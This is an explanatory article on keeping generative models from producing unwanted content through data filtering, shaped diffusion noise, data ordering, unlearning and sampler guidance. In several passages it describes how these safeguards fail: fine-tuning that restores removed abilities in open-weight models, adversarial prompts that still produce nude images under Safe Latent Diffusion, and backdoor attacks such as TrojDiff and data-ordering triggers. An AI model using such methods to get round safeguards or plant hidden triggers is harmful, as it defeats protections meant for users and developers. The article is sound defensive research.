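# Can generative models be kept from producing unwanted content by stopping them from learning it?

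## What does it mean for a generative model to leave out part of its training data?

A generative model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that produces new text, images, sound or other data resembling a collection of examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on generative models of text, and Stable Diffusion generates images. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds to an input) until its output has roughly the same statistics as the examples. Developers collect those examples in bulk, many of them from the internet, and the collections include material that few developers want a model to reproduce, such as laboratory methods useful for biological weapons and people's private details. A developer can let the model learn all of it and try to block bad outputs afterwards, or try to produce a model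 without knowledge of the unwanted material.

In work on that last approach, the forget domain is the content or capability that the developer wants the model to lack. The retain domain is everything the model should still do well, including subjects close to the forget domain. Selective omission means training a model on data while preventing it from learning some part of that data. Scimeca, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What Matters*, used the phrase for image models that ignore corrupted bands of fine or coarse detail, but the idea does not depend on their technique.

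### How a model learns a distribution

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a deep generative model as a neural network that learns a probability distribution over data. For images, this distribution is like a list of every possible image of a given size, with a probability beside each. Plausible street scenes have higher probabilities than television static. Nobody knows the true distribution, p_data, but the training examples are samples from it, and training fits the model's distribution, p_model, to those samples. The model generates an image by sampling from p_model.

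Fitting a model requires a measure of how far its distribution is from the data's, usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average over real data of log(p_data / p_model). If p_model is zero for some kind of image that occurs in the data, the fraction's denominator is zero and the divergence is infinite. As Lai and colleagues point out, this kind of training therefore pushes a model to give some probability to everything in the data. A developer who wants a gap in the model's knowledge has to change something about the ordinary training setup to counter this pressure.

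Language models apply the same principle to text, one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training lowers the average loss across positions, where the loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.7, and a probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of 6.9.

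A diffusion model, the common design for image generators, learns to remove noise. Training takes a clean image x_0 and mixes it with random noise e:

x_t = sqrt(a_t) x_0 + s_t e

The index t measures how corrupted the image is. As t grows, a_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 and s_t rises, with a_t + s_t² always equal to 1. A network called the denoiser receives x_t and t and estimates the noise e, and the loss is the squared difference between its estimate and the actual noise. An estimate of the noise also gives an estimate of the clean image, since x_0 = (x_t − s_t e) / sqrt(a_t). *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) sets out this and related conversions. For example, with a_t = 0.64, s_t = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, a pixel of brightness 1 becomes 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A denoiser that estimates the noise correctly recovers the original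 brightness, (1.1 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 1.

Usually many clean images could have produced the same noisy one, and the best estimate averages over them, giving more weight to the more probable. This is how knowledge of the distribution gets into the denoiser. Dividing the estimated noise by s_t and flipping the sign gives the score, which is the direction of change in which the noisy image becomes more probable fastest. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes this as becoming "more data-like". To make a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and takes many small steps, using the denoiser at each. If the forget domain was in the training data, some of those steps lead towards it.

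### Omission that nobody asked for

Generative models still leave out parts of their training data. The best-known case comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the leading image generators before diffusion models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one producing images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. This training imposes no infinite penalty for missing a category, and GANs are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its data.

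Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, identified which objects GANs leave out. They ran a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with one of 336 object classes, over 10,000 generated images and compared the totals with those for real photographs. A GAN trained on pictures of churches produced too few people, cars and fences. The researchers then took real photographs containing those objects and searched for the closest image that the generator's later layers could make. Large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence were missing from these reconstructions. The generator rendered the scene without the missing objects rather than replacing them with smears or noise.

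Those gaps narrowed as GANs improved. On bedroom pictures, Bau and colleagues scored the mismatch in object statistics at 428 for WGAN-GP, 85 for Progressive GAN and 23 for StyleGAN, which still drew too few doors, wardrobes and people. Diffusion models also have trouble with rare content. According to *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3.5 can draw a complete rose but omit the smile specified in the prompt.

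Language models miss rare facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers facts that follow no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays. It predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has just finished its main training run will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model will typically give a plausible false date, so users can't tell from its answer that it lacks the fact.

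*Do generative models learn rare generative factors?* (2025), a University of Edinburgh study, used images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In one dataset, each digit was green half the time. In another, every "1" was green and every other digit was red. The researchers trained three types of model on each dataset (a GAN, a diffusion model and a variational autoencoder, which generates from a compressed code) and used separate classifiers to label 1,000 generated images per model. After training on the skewed data, the GAN made 87% of its "1"s green and only about 1% of its other digits green. After balanced training, it made 35% of its "1"s green. In every digit test, the diffusion model associated the rare feature with the digit that had it in the training data.

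The study calls this memorisation and treats it as a failure, because the researchers wanted green to transfer to other digits. But a model that had learned the skewed distribution perfectly would also draw green "1"s and no other green digits. The model had learned green but used it only on the digit that was green in training, so someone who counted only green "7"s would wrongly conclude that it had not learned the colour.

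Accidental omission is not a safeguard, because nobody chooses what the model leaves out. The church GAN dropped what was hard to draw, and Kalai and colleagues' models miss what is rare. Difficulty and rarity have little to do with harm. A dangerous recipe that appears on hundreds of web pages, for example, is neither hard to learn nor rare. Developers also work largely on making models cover their data better, so any protection from poor coverage would shrink with each new version.

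### The deliberate goal

Kong and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*, give the deliberate version a formal target. Call the set of unwanted outputs U. The model should learn the data distribution restricted to the complement of U, meaning everything outside it, and renormalised so that the probabilities again add up to one:

p_target(x) = p_data(x) / (1 − p_data(U)) for x outside U, and 0 for x inside U.

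Suppose an image collection is 50% landscapes, 30% portraits and 20% gore, and gore is unwanted. Removing the gore and dividing the other shares by 0.8 gives a target of 62.5% landscapes and 37.5% portraits, which keeps their ratio of five to three. A model that produced 90% landscapes and 10% portraits would show no gore but would still miss the target, because changing that ratio damages the retain domain. A model that produced 60% landscapes, 36% portraits and 4% gore would keep the ratio but leak gore in about four of every hundred random images.

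Removing the unwanted examples and retraining does not guarantee that the model will reach this target. Kong and Chaudhuri show why with a bell curve. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution and U is everything more than 1.5 from zero, which is about 13% of the probability. If we delete the examples in U and fit a new bell curve to the rest, the new curve is narrower but still puts about 4% of its probability in U, even with unlimited data. This happens because every bell curve has tails, so none can drop to zero at the edge of U.

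Large neural networks are far more flexible than a bell curve, but they also produce things that were not in their data, and much of their value comes from this. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still draw something that resembles him. They distinguish removing the influence of particular training examples from keeping a kind of content out of the outputs, two aims that people often confuse. The restricted distribution expresses the second aim. The survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) also favors the second aim, arguing that similarity to a retrained model is neither necessary nor sufficient.

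U is harder to specify than the formula makes it look. It is easy to check whether a point on a number line lies beyond 1.5, but there is no comparable check for "helps someone make a toxic molecule". A method can only be as precise as the examples, classifier or keyword list used to represent U.

### Where a developer can intervene

A developer can try to prevent unwanted content by changing the data, the training process, the finished weights or the sampler. The safety value of each change depends on how well it still works once someone else has the weights.

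| Place | What the developer does | What someone holding the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Removes forget-domain material before training (data filtering) | Bring the material back, through further training or in the prompt |
| Training process | Changes the noise, the gradients or the loss so that the model does not learn the material | Continue training with ordinary settings on forget-domain data |
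| Finished weights | Changes a trained model so that it loses the material (unlearning, or concept erasure for a named concept in an image generator) | Train further, or edit the weights again |
| Sampler | Steers generation away from the material, or checks the output afterwards | Run a different sampler and delete the check |

Work on image generators often classifies methods differently. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists filtering the dataset, fine-tuning a finished model, guiding generation, and screening outputs. It does not include changes to the original training run, the category to which selective omission in the strict sense belongs.

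Changes to the sampler offer the weakest protection once the weights are released. Kong and Chaudhuri noted that a developer who hands a model to a third party cannot control whether the recipient keeps the filter, and *A Concept is More Than a Word* (2026) says the same of the safety checkers that accompany open image generators. Changes to the weights remain when the model is shared, but they can be shallow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training has repeatedly undone unlearning within dozens of steps. If the training data is filtered, the weights never absorb the removed text, so an attacker has to teach the model the material rather than merely uncover it. Filtering does not protect against an attacker who already has the text.

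All this depends on who holds the weights. With a closed-weight model, the developer runs the model on its own computers and users send prompts. The developer can watch for misuse and repair mistakes. OpenAI, for example, went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after an April 2025 update made the model too flattering. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month, and no one can recall those copies. Some companies keep their models' weights but sell fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), which gives customers part of the power that open weights would give them.

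Casper and colleagues write that anyone can undo the safeguards of any open model with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so a developer can only hope to make this laborious. For open-weight models, the useful question is therefore how much fine-tuning and data it takes to recover what was left out.

### Three tests, and too many units

Ordinary prompting is the mildest test. The tester leaves the model unchanged and asks for content from the forget domain, either directly or with prompts designed to get around the omission. Outsiders can do little else to test a closed model that has no fine-tuning service.

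The fine-tuning test continues training the model, usually on forget-domain material, and measures how quickly the missing ability returns. The test should also include training on harmless data, because Casper and colleagues cite cases in which benign fine-tuning alone restored harmful behaviour.

The third test is recombination, or whether a model can produce what was left out of its training data by combining parts that it learned separately or that the user supplies. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that image models can combine concepts they learned separately, so removing examples of a harmful combination is not enough while both components remain. With language models, the prompt can supply the missing part. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025)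 trained models on text from which they had filtered hazardous biology. The models withstood long fine-tuning attacks but could still use the same knowledge when a prompt contained it, so a good result on one test is poor evidence about another.

Creţu and colleagues measure both prompting and fine-tuning by the time they take an attacker. They add the time needed to adapt the model to the time per attempt multiplied by the number of attempts needed, and require the total to exceed a limit that the developer picks, such as twenty years. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)^n. The leaky model above, with r at 4%, has a 95% chance of producing a gory image within 74 random draws. Cutting the leak rate to 0.1% raises that to about 3,000 draws, which would take one graphics processor an afternoon at a few seconds each. A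 low leak rate therefore gives little protection when attempts are quick and the attacker can recognise success.

Few studies use a common scale. The natural one is the amount of data, compute or money needed to restore a model's forget-domain performance to that of a model trained without any omission. O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. The step count alone is not very informative because it depends on batch size. Their figures work out to 30,000 tokens per step, so an experiment with batches a tenth the size would need ten times as many steps to get through the same text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a 7,000-fold slowdown in "effective compute", which describes how inefficiently the filtered model learned the forget domain during its original training, not how much fine-tuning would restore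 the ability. Creţu and colleagues count queries, which measure the effort of extracting one success and need not involve any recovery of the model's general ability.

Casper and colleagues note that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. They leave open whether obtaining suitable training data would take an attacker longer than the fine-tuning itself.

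## Can changes to training noise or data order make a model ignore chosen information?

A developer can keep all the training data and still change how a model trains on it. In a diffusion model, the kind of noise used in training determines what information the denoiser has to recover. Scimeca and colleagues made models ignore part of their data by leaving chosen frequencies free of noise. The trained models generated images without the corruption that the training data had at those frequencies.

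### Shaping the noise

Spectrally Anisotropic Gaussian Diffusion (SAGD) relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different strengths. Slow waves, which rise and fall a few times across the image, carry broad shapes and shading, while fast waves carry edges and texture. Ordinary training noise is "white", meaning that each pixel gets an independent draw from a bell curve and waves of every frequency have the same average strength.

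SAGD starts from a sheet of white noise e and takes its Fourier transform F(e). It multiplies the wave at each frequency f by a weight w(f), which the developer chooses, and then transforms the result back into pixels:

e_w = F⁻¹[ w(f) · F(e) ]

Training then runs as usual, with the shaped noise e_w in place of e. If w is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary diffusion.

The covariance matrix records how much the noise varies and how its values at different pixels vary together. For SAGD it is

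Σ_w = F⁻¹ Diag(w²) F

The wave at each frequency therefore varies separately, with variance w², where w is the weight at that frequency. A weight of 0.5 leaves a quarter of the normal variance, and a weight of zero leaves none.

Changing the training noise should affect what a denoiser learns, because the denoiser only has to restore what the noise destroys. To separate noise from picture at some frequency, it must learn what pictures usually look like at that frequency. If that frequency gets no noise, the correct noise estimate there is zero for every picture, and the denoiser can output zero without learning anything about pictures.

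Experiments with milder weightings support this. Scimeca and colleagues added so much low-frequency noise to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that mainly fine detail remained. Models trained with noise tilted towards high frequencies then generated better images than standard models. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, a slight tilt towards low frequencies improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 8.68 to 7.55. FID, for which lower is better, is calculated from the mean and covariance of the features that a recognition network called Inception extracts from generated and real images.

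Giving some frequencies less weight is still far from making a model ignore them. Scimeca and colleagues prove that if every weight is above zero, an ideal denoiser recovers the true score of the data as the noise approaches zero. The weights affect which frequencies a real network learns well, but giving a frequency a weight of 0.01 does not remove 99% of what the network learns about it.

### What happens at a weight of zero

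To get the score from the estimated noise ê, SAGD has to undo the shaping:

score = −(1/s_t) Σ_w⁻¹ ê

At a single frequency, this means dividing by w². A weight of 0.5 multiplies the estimate by 4, and 0.01 multiplies it by 10,000. Alido, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Whitened Score Diffusion* that this inversion is why conventional score-based models may handle uneven noise poorly. SAGD's denoiser learns to estimate the noise directly, so its training loss avoids the division.

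At a weight of zero, the noise can no longer move an image in every direction, so its covariance loses rank and has no inverse. Scimeca and colleagues show that the model then learns only a projected score, the true score without its component in the omitted frequencies. The model gets no information about how to change those frequencies to make an image more realistic.

We can follow this with an "image" made of just two numbers, A for the strength of a band we keep and B for the strength of a band we omit. The noise has weight 1 on A and 0 on B. Suppose that A is 5 and that B is also 5, of which 2 comes from a pen stroke and 3 from corruption. With a_t = 0.64, s_t = 0.6 and noise of 0.5 in A, the training input is

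A_t = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 4.3
B_t = 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

The ideal noise estimate for B is zero, so the denoiser estimates the clean value as 4 / 0.8 = 5. It returns B unchanged, including its corruption.

The corruption disappears during generation because the sampler's initial noise has the same shape as the training noise, so B starts at zero. The denoiser estimates zero noise in B, the clean estimate is 0 / 0.8 = 0, and the next step keeps B at zero. Scimeca and colleagues used a sampler that adds no fresh noise between steps, and they specify that samplers that do add noise should shape it in the same way. The finished image has B = 0, so it has lost both the corruption of 3 and the pen stroke of 2.

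Omitting a band can also distort the part we keep. Training never adds noise to B, so the denoiser can use B as a clue to A. An ideal denoiser learns how A varies for each value of B, so a sampler that holds B at zero draws A from the images in which B is zero. If thick digits have almost nothing in the omitted band and thin digits have a lot, the sampler will produce mostly thick digits. Real networks are less exact, but the example shows how omitting a band can skew the retain domain as well as remove detail from it.

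### The handwritten-digit experiment

Scimeca and colleagues tested omission on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They added noise to the training images within one frequency band, then trained a standard diffusion model and a second model with SAGD noise that skipped the same band. They did this for eight bands, together covering 0.1 to 0.9 on their frequency scale, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They then compared the generated digits with clean test images. The method requires knowing the corrupted band in advance.

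SAGD did better in all eight bands, lowering FID by 14% to 27%. For corruption between 0.4 and 0.5, FID fell from 3.43 to 2.92. The largest improvement was in the highest band, where it fell from 3.47 to 2.51.

The scores remain far from those of a model that never saw corruption, although Scimeca and colleagues describe this as recovering the clean distribution. The same paper gives a FID of 0.42 for a standard model trained on clean MNIST. Both sets of scores use features from the same layer of the Inception network, but the 0.42 may come from a different set-up than the corrupted runs. *Shaping Inductive Bias in Diffusion Models Through Frequency-Based Noise Control*, an earlier version of the work by Jiralerspong, Earnshaw and colleagues (2025), reported identical eight-band results but a clean-model score of 0.017. In the 0.4 to 0.5 band, SAGD closed 17% of the gap to a clean score of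 0.42, or 15% of the gap to 0.017, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the result.

Part of the remaining gap is probably due to the loss of legitimate signal along with the corruption. Another part may come from a mismatch between training and generation. Every training image had strong noise in the omitted band, but the sampler gives the denoiser images with nothing in that band.

The experiment also lacks an obvious control: an ordinary model trained on images with the corrupted band filtered out. Anyone who knows which band is corrupted can remove it before training, using the same Fourier transform. That model would lose the same pen strokes, but its training images would match what its sampler produces. The only comparison in either paper is with a standard model trained on the corrupted images, so the results do not show that shaping the noise has any advantage over cleaning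 the data.

### From frequency bands to kinds of content

What developers want to omit is usually a subject, such as gore or a particular person's face, and subjects do not correspond to frequency bands. Photographs of a rifle and an umbrella both have slow waves for overall shape and fast waves for edges, so omitting a middle band would remove some detail from both and leave the rifle recognisable. Scimeca and colleagues list as a limitation that information in the frequency domain does not always translate straightforwardly into visual content. They add that the method suits data with a natural notion of frequency, such as images, video or sound-like signals, and has no obvious form for purely categorical data.

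Noise can be matched more closely to an image's content than this. *Edge-preserving noise for diffusion models* describes a method that reduces the noise wherever brightness changes sharply, so outlines stay visible for longer. But it treats all outlines the same way, so it doesn't single out a particular subject, such as rifles.

A semantic version of SAGD would need a representation of images in which the forget domain has its own direction. Let B now measure how much gore an image contains, with zero meaning none, and let A represent everything else. Training would add noise only to A, and the sampler would start with B at zero. By the argument above, an ideal model would then sample only from images where B is zero, in their original proportions. This is the restricted distribution that Kong and Chaudhuri aim for.

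Even with such a perfect measure, two problems remain. First, a developer who can compute B for every training image can simply delete the images where it is above zero, which is data filtering. Second, the semantic version would be less safe than filtering, because its denoiser trains on gory images with B visible and learns what the rest of the picture looks like when B is high. The model would have learned the forget domain, and only the sampler's starting point would keep it out of the pictures. Anyone who can change the sampler could start it with B at a high value and get gore. They would need to supply only that one number, whereas with a frequency band they would have to supply plausible strengths for many separate waves.

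Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, come closer to a working semantic method, although their aim was to get more use out of poor training data. They keep the noise white and train on each image only at certain noise levels. A classifier learns to tell wanted images from unwanted ones at different noise levels. Under heavy noise, a blurred photograph looks the same as a sharp one, so it can still help train the denoiser. Under very light noise, the denoiser only needs a small patch around each pixel, and a patch of cat fur can look like dog fur, so cat photographs can help train a model of dogs. Between these levels, the classifier can tell the images apart, and training leaves out the unwanted ones.

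Daras and colleagues trained a generator of dog pictures on a tenth of the available dog photographs and got a FID of 12.08, where a lower score means the output is closer to real dog photographs. Adding cat photographs at light noise, with the classifier setting the limit for each photograph, improved the score to 8.92. A fixed noise limit of 0.1 gave 9.85 and a limit of 0.2 gave 11.14, probably because the higher limit has the model learn from larger patches of a cat, which start to look like a cat. So a model can learn texture from one category of images without learning its overall form. However, FID does not count how many cats the model draws.

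The method works best when wanted and unwanted images differ in fine detail, as sharp and blurred images do. Daras and colleagues prove an upper bound on how different two kinds of image can remain after noise of strength σ is added, and the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/σ. The bound is never zero at a finite noise strength, so they accept that some bias always remains. Differences in broad content need much more noise before they vanish, and in the extreme, they write, the method "reduces to a filtering approach". Most forget domains differ from the retain domain in broad content, and the method, like filtering, needs a classifier that recognises them.

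Restricting noise levels may be more useful for stopping a model from copying individual images. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) argues that diffusion models need to memorise their training images only at low noise, and presents a training framework that reduces memorisation while keeping image quality high. This could help protect a private photograph, but a model that doesn't copy any one picture of a subject can still draw the subject well.

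### Side effects of structured noise

Changing the noise can also harm everything a model generates. A denoiser can normally identify the noise in an image by learning what clean images look like, but if the noise has its own pattern, the denoiser can learn that pattern instead. Deng, Ye and Guo (2026) tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input*. They replaced the training noise with number sequences from simple formulas, adjusted so that the values still followed a bell curve and only their order had structure.

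Models trained on patterned noise got better at predicting noise but much worse at making images. To isolate the cause, Deng and colleagues replaced the clean images with random values. For these values, they calculated that the lowest possible loss under patternless noise was 0.184. Models trained on patterned noise had a lower loss than this on fresh noise from the same source, but their loss rose above 0.184 on patternless noise. Shuffling the patterned noise values before training removed most of the advantage in predicting noise and brought image quality close to normal.

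Unlike these streams, SAGD draws its noise at random each time and shapes only the strength of each frequency. Because of this difference and the small models used, the experiments do not show that SAGD would do similar damage. The damage was general, with no sign that it affected one kind of digit or object more than others. The experiments also show that a falling training loss is poor evidence that a model has learned the retain domain, since part of the fall may come from learning the noise.

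Training can tie a noise pattern to a particular kind of content, but the known example makes a model produce that content instead of omitting it. Deng and colleagues discuss TrojDiff, a 2023 attack that adds a fixed pattern to the noise when training on images from a chosen target, such as a single class. A sampler that starts from noise with that pattern then produces the target. As with the gore measure above, the model still learns the content, and a key controls access to it.

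### What diffusion models already leave unlearned

Diffusion models fit their training objective better for some inputs than for others, so a developer might try to steer the gaps towards a forget domain. *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) maps where the gaps are. They depend on the geometry of noisy images, not their subject, so selective underfitting has little to do with selective omission despite the similar name.

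The noisy versions of a training image lie in a thin shell around it because an image has so many values. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. If we add standard noise to each value, the total length of the change is nearly always close to the square root of 3,072, about 55. At most noise levels, the shells of different images do not overlap. Within a shell, the denoiser's best answer is to point straight back to the training image at its centre.

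Song and colleagues found that the models learn this answer well. When they added noise to ImageNet training images and had a large pretrained model remove it, the model returned the original image at most noise levels. During normal generation, however, the sampler leaves the shells after a few steps and enters regions where the denoiser was not directly trained. The network produces new images by extrapolating there. Larger models matched the training objective more closely inside the shells but departed further from it outside them.

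This finding makes accidental or steered omission less likely. If gory photographs are in the training data, the model learns the shells around them like any others, and someone with a noisy copy of one can often use the model to recover it. The finding also makes it harder to predict a model's output from its training signal. When Song and colleagues kept the same small set of training images but applied the training over a wider region of noisy inputs, the models went from producing new images to reproducing the set. A change that seems to restrict what the denoiser learns only locally can therefore alter its behaviour far from the restricted region, so a developer would have to check the generated images to see its effect.

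### Changing the order of the data

Training normally presents examples in random order, in small groups called batches. After each batch, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch fastest. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied what an attacker could do by controlling only this order. They worked with classifiers, which label images or text, rather than generative models, but gradient descent works much the same way in both.

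Write g_j for the gradient of batch j and H_j for the matrix of its second derivatives, which records how the gradient changes as the weights move, both measured at the starting weights. With step size η, the change in the weights after one pass through the data is approximately

−η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_(k<j) H_j g_k

The first sum is the same in any order. The second contains only pairs in which batch k came before batch j, so swapping two batches changes it. As long as the steps are small, batch order has a much smaller effect than the overall pull towards learning everything in the data, including the forget domain. Suppression, by contrast, changes the gradients themselves to push the model away from forget-domain examples.

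The correction can still do a lot of harm over many steps. Shumailov and colleagues used a second, smaller model to estimate the loss on each example and sorted the data by that estimate. On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches cut a classifier's accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. Sorting examples into new batches reduced image classifiers to near-random guessing for almost all of the remaining training. The effect of a single pass of sorted data could last for more than 90 further passes. On a collection of news articles, reordering batches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

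This damage is general, like the damage from patterned noise. The attackers got finer control by choosing ordinary images for each batch so that their combined gradient imitated that of doctored images. On CIFAR-10, this trained a classifier to give a label the attackers had chosen when a certain pattern covered the image. It worked on up to 91% of test images if the attackers had access to the model and 68% if they did not, compared with more than 99% when the training images were doctored. But this attack taught the classifier a new response, and none of the attacks made a classifier lose one chosen class while keeping the others.

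Data order is more promising in language models, because later training can displace what came before. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tested 24 facts, teaching models each one and then ten more in a fixed order. The models then answered questions about the original fact correctly only 8% to 9% of the time when each later fact was taught by repeating one statement, compared with 44% to 48% when the later facts were taught through varied examples. How the researchers had taught the original fact made little difference.

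A developer might try to use this by training on the forget domain early and then on repetitive text to displace it. But nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would forget only the chosen subject, since the later facts were not chosen to target the earlier one. The displaced facts also left traces, as models that had stopped answering questions about a fact typically still gave the original statement a higher probability than they had before learning it. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that training order leaves a trace too, because a simple linear function can read from a language model's internal activations how recently in training it learned something.

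## Can the sampler steer away from content the model has learned?

A diffusion model that has learned the forget domain does not have to draw it. At each step, the sampler uses the denoiser's estimate of the clean image, x̂_0, to compute a slightly less noisy image:

x_next = sqrt(a_next) x̂_0 + s_next ê

Here ê is the noise estimate that goes with x̂_0. If the sampler shifts x̂_0 away from unwanted content before each step, it produces a different image. Researchers call this negative guidance. It doesn't change the weights, so it needs no retraining.

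### Steering with words

Image generators already use guidance to follow prompts. Write D(x_t) for the denoiser's estimate with no prompt and D(x_t, c) for its estimate with prompt c. Classifier-free guidance, the standard method, exaggerates the difference between the two:

x̂_0 = D(x_t) + λ [D(x_t, c) − D(x_t)]

A negative prompt describes what the picture should not contain, such as "blood". The sampler replaces D(x_t) inside the brackets with the estimate for the negative prompt, so each step moves towards the wanted description and away from the unwanted one. *SafeCFG* (2024) argues that this push is equally strong for every picture, which lowers the quality of harmless ones.

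Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) (Schramowski and colleagues, 2023) keeps ordinary guidance and subtracts the term μ [D(x_t, c_unsafe) − D(x_t)], where c_unsafe is a fixed set of unsafe phrases. According to *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), SLD applies this term only when the estimates for the user's prompt and the unsafe phrases are aligned, though a momentum setting can keep it active a little longer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) add in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* that μ grows with the distance between those two estimates. A large distance suggests a safe picture, so while the term is active, SLD steers safer pictures more strongly.

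Steering with a written description of unwanted content can also fail when the prompt doesn't mention that content. MMA-Diffusion is a collection of adversarial prompts designed to produce nude images without explicitly describing nudity. In Kim and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion v1.4, 96.2% of these prompts produced nudity without protection, and 88.1% still did with SLD.

### The Safe Denoiser's correction

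Kim and colleagues steer with example images instead, using a method they call the Safe Denoiser. It starts from an identity about averages. For a noisy image x_t, let w be the probability that the clean image behind it is unsafe. The average that an ideal denoiser returns then splits into a safe part and an unsafe part:

E_data = (1 − w) E_safe + w E_unsafe

Solving for the safe part gives

E_safe = E_data + [w / (1 − w)] (E_data − E_unsafe)

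The fraction w / (1 − w) is the odds that the image is unsafe. A sampler that used the exact E_safe at every step would reach Kong and Chaudhuri's target.

Suppose the data contain only two values, a safe one at −1 and an unsafe one at +1, and w is 0.2 for some noisy input. The ideal denoiser returns 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6. The odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the corrected estimate is

−0.6 + 0.25 × (−0.6 − 1) = −1

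This is exactly the safe value. If the sampler underestimates w as 0.1, it uses odds of 0.11 and gets about −0.78, which is still shifted toward the unsafe value. If it overestimates w as 0.3, it gets about −1.29, which is past the safe value, where there are no data. Kim and colleagues saw both errors in a two-dimensional test. With half the correct weight, some samples fell in the unsafe region, and with double the weight, the sampler also avoided nearby safe points.

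Errors in the denoiser matter more as a picture becomes more clearly unsafe. At w = 0.99, the odds are 99 and the ideal denoiser returns 0.98, so the formula still gives 0.98 + 99 × (−0.02) = −1. But if the network returns 0.99, the result is 0, halfway between safe and unsafe. Correcting early, while w is still small, is therefore better.

### Estimating the weight from a list of images

The pretrained model supplies only E_data. For E_unsafe, the Safe Denoiser uses a negation set of N unsafe images, x^(1) to x^(N), and averages them:

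E_unsafe ≈ Σ_n x^(n) q_t(x_t | x^(n)) / Σ_m q_t(x_t | x^(m))

The function q_t is the bell curve that describes the noise. It is large when adding noise to a listed image could easily have produced x_t, so the images closest to x_t get the most weight in the average.

The odds are harder to compute. They equal the density of x_t under the unsafe data divided by its density under the safe data, each weighted by that group's share of the data. Computing the denominator would require comparing x_t with every safe training image at every step, and Stable Diffusion was trained on billions of images. Kim and colleagues keep only the numerator, which they estimate as the average of q_t over the listed images, and multiply it by a hand-tuned constant η.

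Replacing the denominator with a constant is crude. Suppose two noisy images are equally close to the listed nudes, but one also resembles a hundred times as many safe images, perhaps of swimmers. Its true odds of being unsafe are a hundred times lower, yet both images get the same correction. A threshold helps a little by switching the correction off when the estimated weight is low. The sampler also applies the correction only in roughly the first fifth of the process, because a blend of unsafe images disturbs the fine detail added later. With these approximations, the sampler loses the guarantee that the exact formula provides.

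### Keeping a distance, and when to stop

In *Shielded Diffusion*, Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024) avoid estimating odds. Their method, sparse repellency, places a shield of radius r around each listed image. If the estimated clean image falls inside a shield, the method moves the estimate straight out to the shield's edge; otherwise it does nothing. For example, on a number line with a listed image at 10 and a radius of 3, an estimate of 12 moves to 13.

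This works reliably only if the shields do not overlap. With listed images at 0 and 4 and the same radius, an estimate of 2 gets a push of +1 from one and −1 from the other, so it stays inside both. Kirchhof and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but did not see it cause problems in practice.

In their largest test, Kirchhof and colleagues listed all 1.2 million ImageNet training images to stop a model from copying them. Without protection, 7.60% of 50,000 generated images fell inside the shield around a listed image. Sparse repellency cut this to 1.08% with a quick search for nearby images and 0.16% with a thorough one, but raised the time per image from 2.43 seconds to 4.63 and 13.54 seconds respectively. At a failure rate of 7.60%, discarding bad images and trying again would take only about 2.6 seconds per accepted image, plus the time to check each one, although Kirchhof and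 colleagues call this approach wasteful. Steering makes more sense when nearly every attempt fails. At MMA-Diffusion's 96.2% failure rate, discarding would take about 26 attempts per accepted image.

The shields in this test cover near-copies of an image, but not necessarily other images of the same subject. Kirchhof and colleagues measured distance in the model's compressed representation of images, where pictures with similar colours and composition are close together. A new photograph of a listed dog from another angle could therefore be well outside the shield.

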